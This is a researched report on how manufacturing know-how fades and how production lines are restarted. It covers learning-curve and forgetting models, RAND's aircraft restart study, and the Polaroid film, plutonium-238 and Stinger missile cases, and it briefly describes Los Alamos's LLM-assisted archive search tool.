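AI makes existing records easier to use. To build the search tool Terrier, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory first interviewed weapons experts and charted the connections between the concepts they used. This produced a "knowledge graph", a map of terms and their relations that a computer can process. In the economists' terms, the staff were writing a codebook for the archive. The work was slow, and many documents were badly indexed because older text-recognition software had misread them.

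Over about two years, the team rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to summarise them and pick out keywords. Weapons experts can review these summaries and keywords. A researcher can now ask a chatbot a question, get results from the relevant documents, and ask follow-up questions. The tool has to follow security rules about who may see which file. Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, said that most of the people who created the information are no longer at the laboratory.

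Terrier makes people more likely to find facts that their predecessors recorded. It might also bring together clues from separate files, such as a run of bad batches and a change of supplier in the same month. But it cannot retrieve a measurement that nobody took. Los Alamos's published results also give no figures on whether researchers who use the tool solve production problems faster or make better parts.

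Video and sensors could also record details that nobody has yet recognised as important. A film of a working TEA laser would probably have shown where the capacitor stood, even if the person filming did not know that its position mattered. AI could search thousands of hours of such recordings for differences between good and bad batches. However, sensors measure only what somebody chose to measure, so a temperature probe would not detect an impurity.

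A proper test of any such system would give the recordings to one group of newcomers and an experienced teacher to another, then compare how many acceptable parts each group made and how long it took to reach a steady rate. Counting the hours recorded or documents indexed would not show how well newcomers learn. Testing whether an AI tutor could replace the teacher would require a separate comparison. Los Alamos does not rely on its archive alone. Jason Kritter, who runs the division responsible for its classified library, also stresses mentoring and the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge, for lessons that manuals and databases do not contain.

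## How fast does production skill fade, and how is the loss measured?

Engineers and economists usually measure lost production skill in hours of labour. They compare the hours a unit takes after a production break with the hours it would have taken if work had continued. Analysts estimate the second figure from the learning curve, because labour per unit was still falling when production stopped.

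### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published evidence that the labour in an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. The usual formula is

$$T(x) = T(1)\,x^{b}, \qquad b = \log_2(\text{slope})$$

where T(x) is the labour for unit number x and T(1) is the labour for the first unit. The slope is the share of labour that remains each time total output doubles. With an 85 per cent slope, b is about −0.234. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 850, the fourth 723, the eighth 614 and the 50th 400.

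Some writers give a learning rate, which is the share of labour saved, instead of a slope, which is the share that remains. A 15 per cent learning rate is therefore the same as an 85 per cent slope. An 85 per cent slope is realistic for modern aircraft. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, estimated slopes of 85 to 86 per cent for the F/A-18E/F and F-22A fighters, using prices because labour hours were not available.

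Most of the saving comes early. In the example, the hours needed to build a unit fall by 386 between the first unit and the eighth, and by only another 214 between the eighth and the 50th.

The formula describes how labour per unit falls without explaining why. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and proposed three explanations. Workers get faster with practice, but over the same months a firm may also cut labour by buying better machines, reorganising the work or letting quality slip. The cause matters after a break in production because a firm can lose its experienced workers and still have its new machines.

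### Two estimates for the same break

Birkler works through a method that George Anderlohr devised for contract negotiations, where the government and the manufacturer had to agree on how much learning a break in production had destroyed. Anderlohr divided learning among five factors, each weighted at 20 per cent in his example of a six-month break.

| Factor | What survives the break | Learning kept | Learning lost |
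|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers | 75% are available, with 67% of their learning | 10% | 10% |
| Supervisors | 75% are available, with 67% of their learning | 10% | 10% |
| Continuity of production | Nothing, because the workstations have gone | 0% | 20% |
| Special tooling | 60% is available | 12% | 8% |
| Methods | 90% of the instruction sheets are usable | 18% | 2% |
| Total | | 50% | 50% |

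Suppose the factory had built 50 units before the break, on the 85 per cent curve. Labour had fallen from 1,000 hours to 400, so the factory had learned to save 600 hours per unit. It loses half of that, and the next unit takes 700 hours. The formula then gives the point on the old curve where production resumes:

$$x = \left(\frac{700}{1000}\right)^{1/b} \approx 4.6$$

After 50 units and a six-month break, the factory is back where it was between its fourth and fifth units.

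The US Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division (ASD) had a simpler 1957 model, in which the loss depends only on the length of the break. A six-month break sets the factory back on its learning curve by 40 per cent of the units it has built, and a 48-month break sets it back to the start. In Anderlohr's example, the factory had built 50 units, so it would go back 20 and resume at unit 30, which takes about 450 hours on the same curve.

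Most of the gap between 450 and 700 hours arises because Anderlohr subtracts hours and the ASD model subtracts units. The last 20 units before the break had together saved only about 50 hours, so losing them adds little time. Losing 300 hours of savings sets the factory back more than 45 units. If Anderlohr had applied his 50 per cent loss to units, production would have resumed at unit 25 and about 470 hours, close to the ASD result. It therefore means little to say that a factory has "lost half its learning" without specifying whether that is half the hours saved or half the units built.

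The gap is smaller over a whole order. The next 50 units would take about 18,200 hours without a break, about 19,800 (9 per cent more) if production restarts at unit 30, and about 23,900 (31 per cent more) if it restarts at unit 4.6. These totals hold only if workers relearn along the old curve, but Birkler found that labour hours usually fell more slowly after real restarts.

Anderlohr's weights and percentages are also matters of judgement. With favourable inputs, his method gives a loss of only 15 per cent for a 12-month break. Researchers at the Aerospace Corporation, who built a more detailed model, GAPMODEL, did not believe the loss could be that low. They gave production workers half the weight and tooling only 8 per cent. They checked their results against records from the Minuteman missile programme, where breaks had lasted 3 to 28 months. In one set of data the model was off by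 7.75 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most. This is encouraging, but it covers only parts of one missile, and the default weights came from past aerospace programmes and may not suit a foundry or a shipyard.

Other estimators disagreed about whether the length of the break matters much. The US Army found that helicopters built after a 13-month break cost 23.9 per cent more than the old curve implied. It then used the same percentage to price an order after a break of at least two years. The Defense Contract Audit Agency compared two types of ship, found a greater loss after 14 months than after 22, and concluded that shipyards lose most of what they will lose in the first 14 months. The comparison is weak evidence because the ships were different, but the auditors also reasoned, plausibly, that much of a yard's learning is in its documents on past problems and in the way it schedules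 and lays out the work. Lockheed likewise told Birkler's team that the loss stayed below 100 per cent even after ten years, as long as the approach to tooling did not change, whereas the ASD model predicts a total loss after four.

Thomas Gilbride, a Navy analyst, estimated the loss of skill partly from what workers did during the break, since making spare parts for the same product keeps them in practice. He also assumed that a long production run before the break would reduce the loss. His method was partly a way to agree on a price, so it also adjusts for the type of contract, which can affect how many hours a manufacturer proposes.

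### Forgetting as a monthly rate

Economists have tried to estimate forgetting from production records, including those of factories that never closed. They treat experience as a stock that drains a little every month and that new output refills:

$$E_t = \lambda E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here E is experience, q is the number of units built in a month, and λ is the fraction of experience that the factory retains from one month to the next. Labour per unit follows the learning curve, with E in place of the total number of units built. If λ is 1, experience does not fade and the formula reduces to the ordinary learning curve. If λ is below 1, a unit built last month contributes more to E than one built five years ago.

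If a factory makes q units every month and retains a fraction λ of its experience from one month to the next, its experience levels off at q/(1 − λ), where each month's production only replaces the experience lost. With λ at 0.96, the ceiling is 25 months of output, however long the factory has been running. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives a similar plateau from a general model, as a balance between mastering and forgetting, without assuming a fixed limit in the learner.

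Steady production makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that the same smooth data could fit either a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 per cent rate with 5 per cent forgetting. Researchers therefore look for factories whose output rose and fell sharply.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this depreciation model in 1990 in a study of Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them in about four years, the largest production run of any ship design. Argote and her colleagues used data from 13 yards. Bongers reports their estimate that only 3.2 per cent of a yard's experience at the start of a year would remain at the end, which works out at a loss of about 25 per cent a month.

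Benkard applied the model to the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year, and Benkard had labour hours for 238. The early aircraft followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Labour per aircraft then rose to a second peak at the 181st, in March 1980.

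An ordinary learning curve accounts for a little over half of the variation in Lockheed's labour hours. Benkard's preferred version, which adds forgetting and lets experience carry over only partly between models of the aircraft, accounts for about 93 per cent. Benkard estimated λ at 0.96, meaning that Lockheed lost 4 per cent of its experience each month. About 70 per cent of experience carried over to the L-1011-500, a shorter model introduced in 1978, so the first -500 needed about 25 per cent more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have.

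Benkard attributes the forgetting to labour turnover. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and when orders recovered it often could not get the same people back. A union agreement made this worse by giving senior workers the right to move into better jobs when they became vacant and to displace junior workers during layoffs. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs, all of whom might need retraining. Much of the lost experience may have belonged to people who still worked for Lockheed but in different jobs.

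By these estimates, experience would level off at the equivalent of 41 aircraft at Lockheed's average rate of about 20 a year. At four a year, its lowest rate, experience would level off at about eight, and each aircraft would take roughly 2.7 times as many hours as at the average rate. A warm line running at four a year would keep some people in practice, but the firm would still have a lot to relearn when orders returned.

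### What is left after one year and five years

If production stops completely, no new output replaces the experience that fades, and the fraction left after n months is λ to the power n, where λ is the fraction retained each month. Small differences in λ then lead to very large differences in how much experience is left.

| Experience lost per month | Left after one year | Left after five years |
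|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | Almost nothing |
| 6% | 48% | 2% |
| 4% | 61% | 9% |
| 3% | 69% | 16% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The 25 per cent rate comes from Argote and her colleagues and the 4 per cent rate from Benkard. The other rows reflect later work on the Liberty ships by the economist Peter Thompson. His 2007 paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found rates of forgetting "much smaller than previously reported" that "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, who puts Thompson's estimates at 3 to 6 per cent a month and concludes that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That holds at 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

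The percentage rise in labour hours differs from the percentage of experience lost. On Benkard's figures, a one-year stoppage removes 39 per cent of Lockheed's experience and raises the labour hours for the next aircraft by about 36 per cent. A five-year stoppage removes 91 per cent of the experience and raises the hours to nearly five times their previous level.

### Why the Liberty ship estimates differ

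Two studies of the wartime Liberty ship programme disagree sharply about how much its builders forgot. The difficulty begins with measuring how much they had learned. Leonard Rapping's 1965 study made the Liberty ship a standard example of learning by doing, but neither Rapping nor Argote and her colleagues had figures for the yards' equipment. They instead used the number of ways, the berths on which a yard builds hulls, and that number hardly changed.

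Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found better records in the US National Archives for Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Calship's first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and its last Liberty took 475,000. Only a third of the money the government approved for the yard was for the initial construction of the ways and their supporting facilities. The government approved $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment after the yard had started 19 ships, and $1.9 million for larger cranes and more welding equipment after 50. Equipment and total output therefore rose together, so an analyst who leaves out the equipment will attribute its effect to experience.

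Thompson argued that the large investments in equipment were prompted by the government's unexpected orders for more ships, which they immediately followed, rather than by managers learning from experience what to buy. Investment and learning can't be separated completely, though, since the vice-chairman of the commission in charge of the programme told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted".

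Counting only the hours needed to build a Liberty ship overstates how much skill the yards gained, because some of the apparent progress came from lower quality. Bonuses for fast work encouraged bad welding, supervision was poor, and more than a tenth of the fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. The more productive a yard was when it built a ship, the more likely that ship was to crack.

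The first ships were slow partly because the yards were unfinished. Thompson estimated that low labour productivity on roughly the first dozen ships could explain perhaps half of the productivity growth during the war. In a 1997 paper, he concluded that learning by doing explained almost none of the growth. The more cautious published version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), found that estimates of learning were sensitive to the new data on equipment and that the yards had achieved part of the gain by sacrificing quality.

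An analyst who treated every ship as identical could also mistake the extra work on a tanker for lost skill. Calship built only standard Liberty ships until April 1943, then added 30 tankers, and its hours per ship varied unusually widely while it was building them. Thompson's 2007 study controlled for the mix of ships, tried other forms of the learning curve and examined labour turnover. It is better evidence on forgetting than the 1990 estimate because it used fuller records of what each yard built. A loss of 25 per cent a month is also hard to believe for yards that kept working throughout the war.

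### Strikes, parts and managers at the aircraft plants

Economists also disagree about the L-1011. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski compared costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at McDonnell Douglas, which made the MD-80 airliner. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes their results. Production workers were away during the strikes and could forget their skills, but supervisors and managers took their places on the line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Kleiner and his colleagues concluded that individual workers had forgotten a little but the organisation had lost hardly any know-how.

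The researchers also built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages and airliners grounded for maintenance. Grounded airliners matter because their owners may ask the manufacturer to take parts out of unfinished aircraft. The model matched the MD-80's costs closely, even when costs rose along with output. It also left a much smaller role for forgetting at Lockheed, although the researchers had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on MD-80 costs as economists at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what had gone wrong on the production line.

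Benkard had already considered the 1977 strike at Lockheed and found that it did not explain the rise in hours. The strike happened when output was very low, and the second peak in labour came more than two years later. Input prices, the rate of production and the cost of changing that rate did not explain the rise either. But Benkard had very little data on materials, so parts shortages remain a serious alternative explanation. Shortages would be most likely when Lockheed was increasing output, which is also when it was training new workers.

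The strikes are weaker evidence against forgetting than they look, because most of the same people return to the same jobs afterward. After a layoff, many never return and others end up in different jobs. The strikes show that a plant can keep its know-how for some months if its managers stay and do the work. They do not test the effect of workforce turnover, which Benkard gave as the reason for the loss.

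In a study of ambulance companies, *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) separated the loss of staff from the fading of skill in those who remain, and found that fading skill contributed sizeably to forgetting. If that is true of a factory, paying workers to stay through a break would not be enough, because they would also need something to practise on. A study of a car plant by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson suggests that know-how can also survive outside the workforce. According to Bongers, they found that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of what the plant had learned. A car plant can build improvements into its equipment and routines, whereas an airliner depends more on the people assembling it, who may spend up to four weeks on a single assembly and so rarely repeat some tasks.

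The highest recent estimates of forgetting come from Bongers's study of fighters. For the F/A-18E/F, only about 7 per cent of experience appeared to survive from one year to the next, and Bongers concluded that the makers of the F-22A and F-35A retained none. These results are doubtful. The study used one price per year for each aircraft, so it had only nine observations for the F-35A. For the F-22A, the estimated fraction retained was 2.5, which is impossible, and the margin of error was wide enough to include perfect retention. If almost nothing survives from year to year, experience is nearly the same as the current year's output, so apparent forgetting may be the ordinary economies of a large order. The model fitted the F/A-18E/F data slightly better when Bongers left out forgetting and included the size of each year's order.

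### Applying the rates to long breaks

These monthly rates come mostly from slowdowns, strikes and changes of product at firms that kept their plants and many of their staff. Even the breaks in the Minuteman data lasted little more than two years. A restart after 15 years is far outside that range, and the formula gives strange results over such long gaps. Benkard's estimates imply that if Lockheed had stopped after years of steady production at its average rate, ten years later it would have had less experience than building one aircraft provides, and the next L-1011 would have taken more labour than the first. Birkler's team found nothing like this in real aircraft restarts, where the first new unit took on average about half the production labour of the original first unit.

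A likely reason is that some kinds of experience fade much faster than others. A welder's speed may decline within months, while a corrected drawing or a fixture stays useful for decades if somebody keeps it. A single monthly rate averages the two, so over a long break it will overstate the loss at a firm that has kept its tools and records.

The same rate could greatly understate the loss at a firm that has closed or a supplier that has moved to other work. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), which draws on the Olympics, argues that long gaps between projects erode an organisation's memory and scatter its teams. Know-how can also disappear all at once, as when the only person who can set up a furnace retires. None of the studies of ships and aircraft measured such a loss, because their data came from producers that were still delivering.

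Labour hours are also a poor guide to whether a producer can make the product at all. An old learning curve would not have predicted how long the FOGBANK team would take to find the missing impurity. For a restart like that, better measures are the time until the first acceptable unit and the share of output that passes inspection.

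## How have past restarts turned out?

Aircraft makers have reopened closed production lines with far less trouble than NNSA had in making FOGBANK again. Birkler's 1993 study for RAND drew on schedules, labour records and plans from the manufacturers of 11 aviation programmes. Seven had restarted production: the C-5 transport, the B-1 bomber, the U-2R reconnaissance aircraft, the OV-10 light aircraft, the Jetstar business jet, the LAMPS naval helicopter and the AGM-65 missile. Manufacturers had planned or seriously considered restarting the other four: the S-3 anti-submarine aircraft, the CH-46 helicopter, the F-117 and the Boeing 707. Birkler's team had hoped to cover many kinds of weapon, but found records of large restarts almost only in aviation.

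### Time and one-time work

Restarts took one to two years less than the original programmes from contract to first delivery. For major aircraft, restarts averaged about three years, roughly as long as the slowest components take to arrive. A new order at a factory already in production would have had to wait for many of the same components, so relearning may have added little to the schedule. Birkler thought the advantage of a restart over a new design was even larger than this, because the armed forces already had the mechanics, manuals and spares for an aircraft in service.

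Restarts also needed much less one-time labour, such as designing and installing tools. Birkler put this at about a tenth of the original hours, but only the contractors for the C-5 and the S-3 had counted their one-time hours separately. The C-5 restart took 11 per cent of the original one-time hours. For the S-3, Lockheed's proposal came to 10 per cent, and the proposal from LTV, which built about half of the aircraft's structure, came to 5 per cent. Both S-3 figures are forecasts, and Birkler assumed that Lockheed had based its forecast partly on the C-5. The estimate therefore rests on one completed restart, of an aircraft that Lockheed had continued to maintain and make spare parts for.

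### Cheaper first units, slower improvement

Birkler also compared the recurring labour, the hours that go into each unit. The table gives the averages.

| Kind of labour | Restart's first unit, as a share of the original's | Range | Comparisons | Original slope | Restart slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 52% | 29–82% | 10 | 80% | 88% |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 35–74% | 4 | 76% | 84% |
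| Tooling | 40% | 18–55% | 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Engineering | 29% | 6–53% | 3 | 61% | 79% |

The study's summary gives 20 per cent for engineering, but the three observations behind that figure (6, 28 and 53 per cent) average 29 per cent. These observations and the three for tooling all come from the C-5 restart and the two S-3 proposals, so the averages for production labour are more reliable.

A higher slope means slower improvement. Birkler had 37 pairs of learning curves, some of which included one-time labour. In every pair, the restart began with less labour than the original and then improved more slowly. The pairs come from only nine programmes, so they are not fully independent.

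Birkler left the B-1 out of this count because it was cancelled before reaching full production. Its restart needed more tooling labour than the original programme had, because the first run stopped before the factory was equipped to build bombers in quantity.

Taking half the labour of the original first unit is only a modest improvement, because that unit took the most labour of any in the original run. In 16 of the 20 comparisons of recurring labour, the first unit after the restart took at least as many hours as the tenth unit of the original run. Factories that had built many units before the break had therefore lost much of the efficiency they had gained.

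The average figures for production labour show how the two curves relate. Suppose the original first unit took 100 units of labour on an 80 per cent slope, and the restart's first unit took 52 on an 88 per cent slope. The restart's tenth unit takes 34, against 48 in the original run, and its 50th takes 25 against 28. The curves cross where

$$100\,x^{\log_2 0.80} = 52\,x^{\log_2 0.88}, \qquad x = \left(\frac{100}{52}\right)^{1/\log_2 1.1} \approx 116$$

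At about the 116th unit, both runs take roughly 22 units of labour, and each later unit takes more labour in the restart. The restart still uses about 16 per cent less labour in total over the first 116 units. These figures are only an illustration, because they combine averages and do not describe any actual aircraft. Aerospace analysts told Birkler that real curves flatten out and do not cross, though in a few of the programmes they did. Birkler also doubted that a contractor would let its labour hours stay above the old curve for long.

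Manufacturers attributed the cheaper start mainly to having already solved problems in the original programme. Original programmes almost always suffered from late or incomplete data, which led to errors in the drawings and then to parts that were hard to make or did not fit together. A restart begins with corrected drawings, and managers remember where the problems were. Those corrections may also explain the slower improvement, since the factory has fewer left to make. Birkler adds that a manufacturer's methods change during the break as it works on other products, so workers and foremen may have to learn a new process to build the same aircraft.

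### Does a longer break cost more?

Birkler tested whether the length of the break, the number of units built before it, or the original labour figures best predicted labour hours after a restart. For recurring labour, the original first-unit hours and learning-curve slope were good predictors, and the length of the break added nothing useful. A possible reason is that almost all the learning a factory will lose is lost within a year or two, as manufacturers at a 1992 workshop agreed. This conflicts with the models of monthly forgetting.

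The result is weaker than the manufacturers' confidence might suggest. It comes from 20 comparisons (17 without the missile), several involving the same aircraft. A sample this small could easily fail to show a moderate effect of time.

The length of the break did matter when Birkler included one-time labour. A ten-year gap multiplied the estimated labour for the first unit by 2.3 or 3.1, depending on which comparisons Birkler used. The higher figure comes from only three programmes, two of them proposals, and Birkler called the margins of error "disturbingly high". It is still plausible that a longer break increases the labour needed, because tools, suppliers and parts keep disappearing.

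### The conditions behind the results

Birkler concluded that restarting production of an aircraft or missile can be fairly uncomplicated if the original manufacturer is still in business and the critical information and main jigs and fixtures survive. The critical information includes process standards and the list of key suppliers. Jigs and fixtures are the frames that hold parts in position during fabrication and assembly. The original building is not necessary, since manufacturers have often moved the tools elsewhere.

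A restart is also easier if the product is still in service. Aircraft in use need repairs, so many of the old suppliers are still making parts for them. Birkler found that several restarts would clearly have taken more time and money if the manufacturer had not also been the overhaul depot. All the aircraft in the study were still flying, so some of the people and suppliers from the "closed" programmes had kept up their skills.

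These findings rest on few restarts and few types of weapon, and hardly any of the programmes had prepared for a restart with a smart shutdown. Birkler had no data on restarts after the original developer and producer had gone. Anecdotes suggested that such a restart would still be possible, but its cost, duration and risk were "speculative". Every restarted programme in the study could also hire workers who were already trained or quick to train. Without such workers a restart might be much less practical, although Birkler notes that starting a new design might then be harder still.

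These caveats exclude the cases that people worry about most. Two later restarts, of instant film and a spacecraft fuel, did not meet Birkler's conditions.

### Instant film without the old ingredients

Polaroid stopped making instant film in June 2008 and closed its factories in Mexico and the Netherlands, according to Make's *The Impossible Project*. A group of investors, enthusiasts and former Polaroid employees, called the Impossible Project, set out to save the Dutch plant at Enschede. They bought the machinery in December 2008 and took a ten-year lease on the factory, according to EMULSIVE's *Squaring the circle*.

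The group began with unusually good assets. Springwise reported that the plant was still connected and operational, could make up to 100 million units of film a year, and was worth about €100 million, though that was not the price the group paid. The building came with the machines for coating, cutting and packaging the film. Hagley's *Impossible Project* (2016) described many of them as looking more than 50 years old. The group had hired experienced film specialists, and people still owned cameras that needed the film.

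The group had no right to use Polaroid's formulas and no supply of some key components, which nobody made any longer. According to EMULSIVE, the group had to re-engineer the film from scratch because it lacked those rights. In its own announcement, reproduced by Make, the group described developing a new product with new components as its aim. The missing components would have forced much of that work even if the group had held the rights, because even a complete formula is of little use without its ingredients.

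The group was making film again by March 2010 (Michigan Public, 2010). The break had lasted less than two years, but the early film was much worse than Polaroid's. According to Technologist's *The Impossible Project*, a picture took more than an hour to appear and its quality was unreliable. Experienced people using their own machines could no longer make a good product because their inputs had changed. The FOGBANK team had a similar difficulty when a purer material made its product worse.

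The new business was also much smaller. Wallpaper's *The rebirth of Polaroid* reported an initial plan for about 3 million films a year, aimed at an artistic market. In 2015 the group sold more than 1 million packs. According to Technologist, people took more than a billion instant photographs a year with Polaroid cameras in the 1970s.

The restart lasted, however. The group took over Polaroid itself in 2017, and its members still run the factory with a few of the original staff, according to PetaPixel's *Inside the Only Polaroid Factory in the World* (2026). PetaPixel's *A Look Inside Polaroid’s Only Film Factory on Earth* (2025) reports that the Enschede factory makes all the Polaroid film on sale. Buyers who valued the film for its own sake would pay for an imperfect version while the makers improved it, but a warhead programme or an airline could not have accepted early output of that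 quality.

### Plutonium-238 for spacecraft

NASA uses plutonium-238 for heat and electricity on spacecraft that cannot rely on sunlight. The Savannah River plant in South Carolina produced about 300 kg over 28 years, ending in 1988 (Zillmer, Parkison and colleagues, 2024, *History of Pu-238 Production Restart Efforts*). The United States then used its stockpile and bought more from Russia until 2009. The Department of Energy, which makes the material for NASA, began work on resuming production in 2011.

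The department made its first new plutonium-238 in 2015, after a break of 27 years, according to GAO's *Space Exploration* (2017). By 2017 it had produced 100 grams. The original aim was at least 1.5 kg a year by 2018, about a seventh of Savannah River's average output. The department's expected date for reaching full production then moved from 2019 to 2021, 2023 and 2025, according to Business Insider's *NASA's future missions to Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, and beyond*. The formal deadline became 2026.

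Plutonium-238 output continued to fall short. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Its Radioisotope Power Systems Program* (2023) found that the Department of Energy had made 0.77 kg from 2018 to 2021, about half of the planned 1.5 kg. In June 2023, 12 years after the project began, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which leads the production work, shipped 0.55 kg. The department described this shipment as about ten times larger than earlier ones.

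The estimated cost of re-establishing production also rose, from between $85 million and $125 million to about $235 million, according to *Plutonium Supply for Robotic NASA Missions Probed by Science Committee, GAO* (Thomas, 2017). Exchange Monitor's *DOE Makes Headway on NASA Plutonium, But Has Far to Go* reports that NASA had paid the department an average of $50 million a year since 2014 to support the programme. By 2023 NASA was budgeting $102.8 million a year for production and related activities.

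The government ran both the old programme and the new one, so the original maker legally still existed, but the work moved to another laboratory with different facilities and under different regulations. The options study in the early 2010s had looked for a plan that needed no new separation technology. But Adam Parkison, who managed the programme at Oak Ridge, said in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Pu-238 shipment quantity 'opens the tap' for space missions* that "we had to start nearly from scratch", and called the work a research and development effort.

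Lost know-how was only one cause of the delay. A GAO director told Congress that uncertain funding had led the department to manage the project in short, separate segments, and in 2017 GAO found that the department still had no plan with milestones. NASA was also in no hurry. One of its officials testified that year that budgets limited new missions more than the plutonium supply did, and that the stockpile would last until 2025. The project could slip for years without much consequence, so the 12 years it took are weak evidence of how fast an urgent restart could have gone.

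### Rebuilding a line after its maker has closed

The inspector general's audit also describes a restart of the kind missing from Birkler's data. NASA wants to revive a type of generator that powered some of its deep-space missions, including Cassini and New Horizons. The company that made the generator's thermocouples, which turn heat into electricity, has gone out of business. The two firms working on the new generator had no experience with the technology.

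The auditors saw a high risk that the production line could not be re-established and a significant risk that parts would become obsolete. The generator project had already cost at least $65 million more than first estimated. In 2020 NASA formed a task force of specialists from several laboratories to help the manufacturer. It also planned to refurbish an old generator in case the new ones were late.

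Its project managers, however, classed the thermocouple as "heritage" technology because it had already flown, and they saw no need to check its readiness often. The auditors disagreed because a proven design does not guarantee that a new workforce can make it. NNSA had shown the same confidence about FOGBANK. The auditors assessed risk partway through the project, so their findings do not establish that the restart failed.

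### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

People who write about lost know-how return to a few troubled cases, which make restarts look harder than they usually are. Auditors investigate programmes that miss deadlines, and journalists like stories such as that of FOGBANK, a secret material that nobody could make. A restart that delivers on time leaves little record beyond a contract and invoices, so successes such as the second production run of the Jetstar are far less well known.

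Birkler found that ammunition plants routinely stop and restart lines for small munitions. In 1992, the Army's munitions command listed problems with these restarts for Birkler's study. It could find nobody who had ever run the line for a 16-inch shell last made in the 1950s. Idle machines tended to break down even with regular maintenance. Changes that the Army had allowed by waiver might never have been recorded in the drawings, and the plant might have to requalify the whole process. Many of the difficulties in the famous cases are therefore ordinary ones that plants often overcome. On the related problem of increasing munitions output, Loidolt (2026) writes in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* that American efforts from 2022 to 2024 "did not reveal uniform failure".

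Birkler's sample has the opposite bias. Governments and firms restart production when they expect it to be practical, so the study contains mostly aircraft with a surviving manufacturer and a fleet in service. If a buyer found that nobody could make an old product and bought something else, the product would not appear in a list of restarts. The Impossible Project example has a similar bias, since other enthusiasts may have tried to revive a discontinued product and given up before anyone wrote about them.

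The famous cases and Birkler's aircraft are not enough to estimate how often restarts fail. That would require a list of discontinued products that somebody later wanted again, including those whose buyers gave up, and neither group is close to such a list. They are more useful for comparing the circumstances of restarts that went well and restarts that went badly.

### Conditions that make a restart easier or harder

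The table combines Birkler's conditions with others that the later cases suggest. There are too few cases to rank the conditions, and several of the harder ones tend to occur together.

| Condition | Easier restart | Harder restart |
|---|---|---|
| Original maker | Still in business and servicing the product, as Lockheed was with the C-5 | Closed, as with NASA's thermocouples |
| Workers | The industry still employs people who can do or quickly learn the work | Almost everyone who knew the process has left, as with FOGBANK |
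| Records and rights | Process standards and supplier lists survive, and the maker may use them | Few records survive, as with FOGBANK, or the new owner has no rights to the formulas, as with instant film |
| Tools | The main jigs and fixtures are in storage | The owner has dismantled the plant, as with FOGBANK |
| Parts and materials | Suppliers still make them for repairs | Nobody makes key components, as with instant film |
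| Site and rules | The old process suits the factory and meets current regulations | A new site and new rules require a different process, as with plutonium-238 |
| Earlier production | The first run reached full production, as with the C-5 | The first run ended early, as with the B-1 |
| Funding | The buyer commits money for the whole restart | Money arrives in short, uncertain instalments, as with plutonium-238 |
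| Early quality | Customers will buy imperfect output, as with instant film | Output must meet a strict specification from the first unit, as with FOGBANK |

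## Why did it take years to raise Stinger missile production?

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile. The US Army first fielded it in 1981, and Raytheon, part of the defence company RTX, builds it in Tucson, Arizona. In the two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States promised Ukraine more than 1,400 Stingers from its own stocks. The Army signed a contract for replacements that May but did not expect them until 2026. Raytheon had to train people to build the missile, bring old test equipment back into use, and redesign electronic parts that nobody made any longer. The redesign probably delayed the new missiles at least as much as the shortage of skilled workers did.

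### Four years of plans

The Army accepted its last new Stingers in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Defense Production for Ukraine* (Nicastro, Bowen and colleagues, 2024). In April 2022 Raytheon's chief executive, Greg Hayes, told analysts that the Department of Defense had not bought a Stinger in about 18 years. He did not expect a large order until 2023 or 2024 (Selinger, *Increasing Stinger missile production will take time, Raytheon CEO says*).

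Slow contracting explains little of the delay. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, found that the Defense Department ordered new Stingers within 20 days of receiving emergency money on 1 May. The contract was worth about $625 million and covered an estimated 1,300 missiles, fewer than half of the 3,000 or more that the United States eventually gave Ukraine.

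*Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*, by Selinger, reports that the Army also planned to raise production by 50 per cent, to 60 missiles a month, by 2025. This implies that Raytheon was already making about 40 a month. In June 2023 Wes Kremer, the president of RTX's Raytheon division, told Defense One, in *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*, that new Stingers would take about 30 months to start coming off the line. It is unclear whether he was counting from the order, which would put the first new missiles in November 2024, or from the interview, which would put them in December 2025.

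In August 2025 Raytheon announced an agreement with the German company Diehl Defence to make Stinger parts in Europe. The target was to at least double capacity within five years, according to Fiorenza in *RTX's Raytheon and Diehl Defence sign MOU on Stinger missile co-production*. Raytheon (2026) said in July 2026 that Diehl would make the guidance section, Dutch suppliers would make other major assemblies, and final assembly and testing would take place in the Netherlands.

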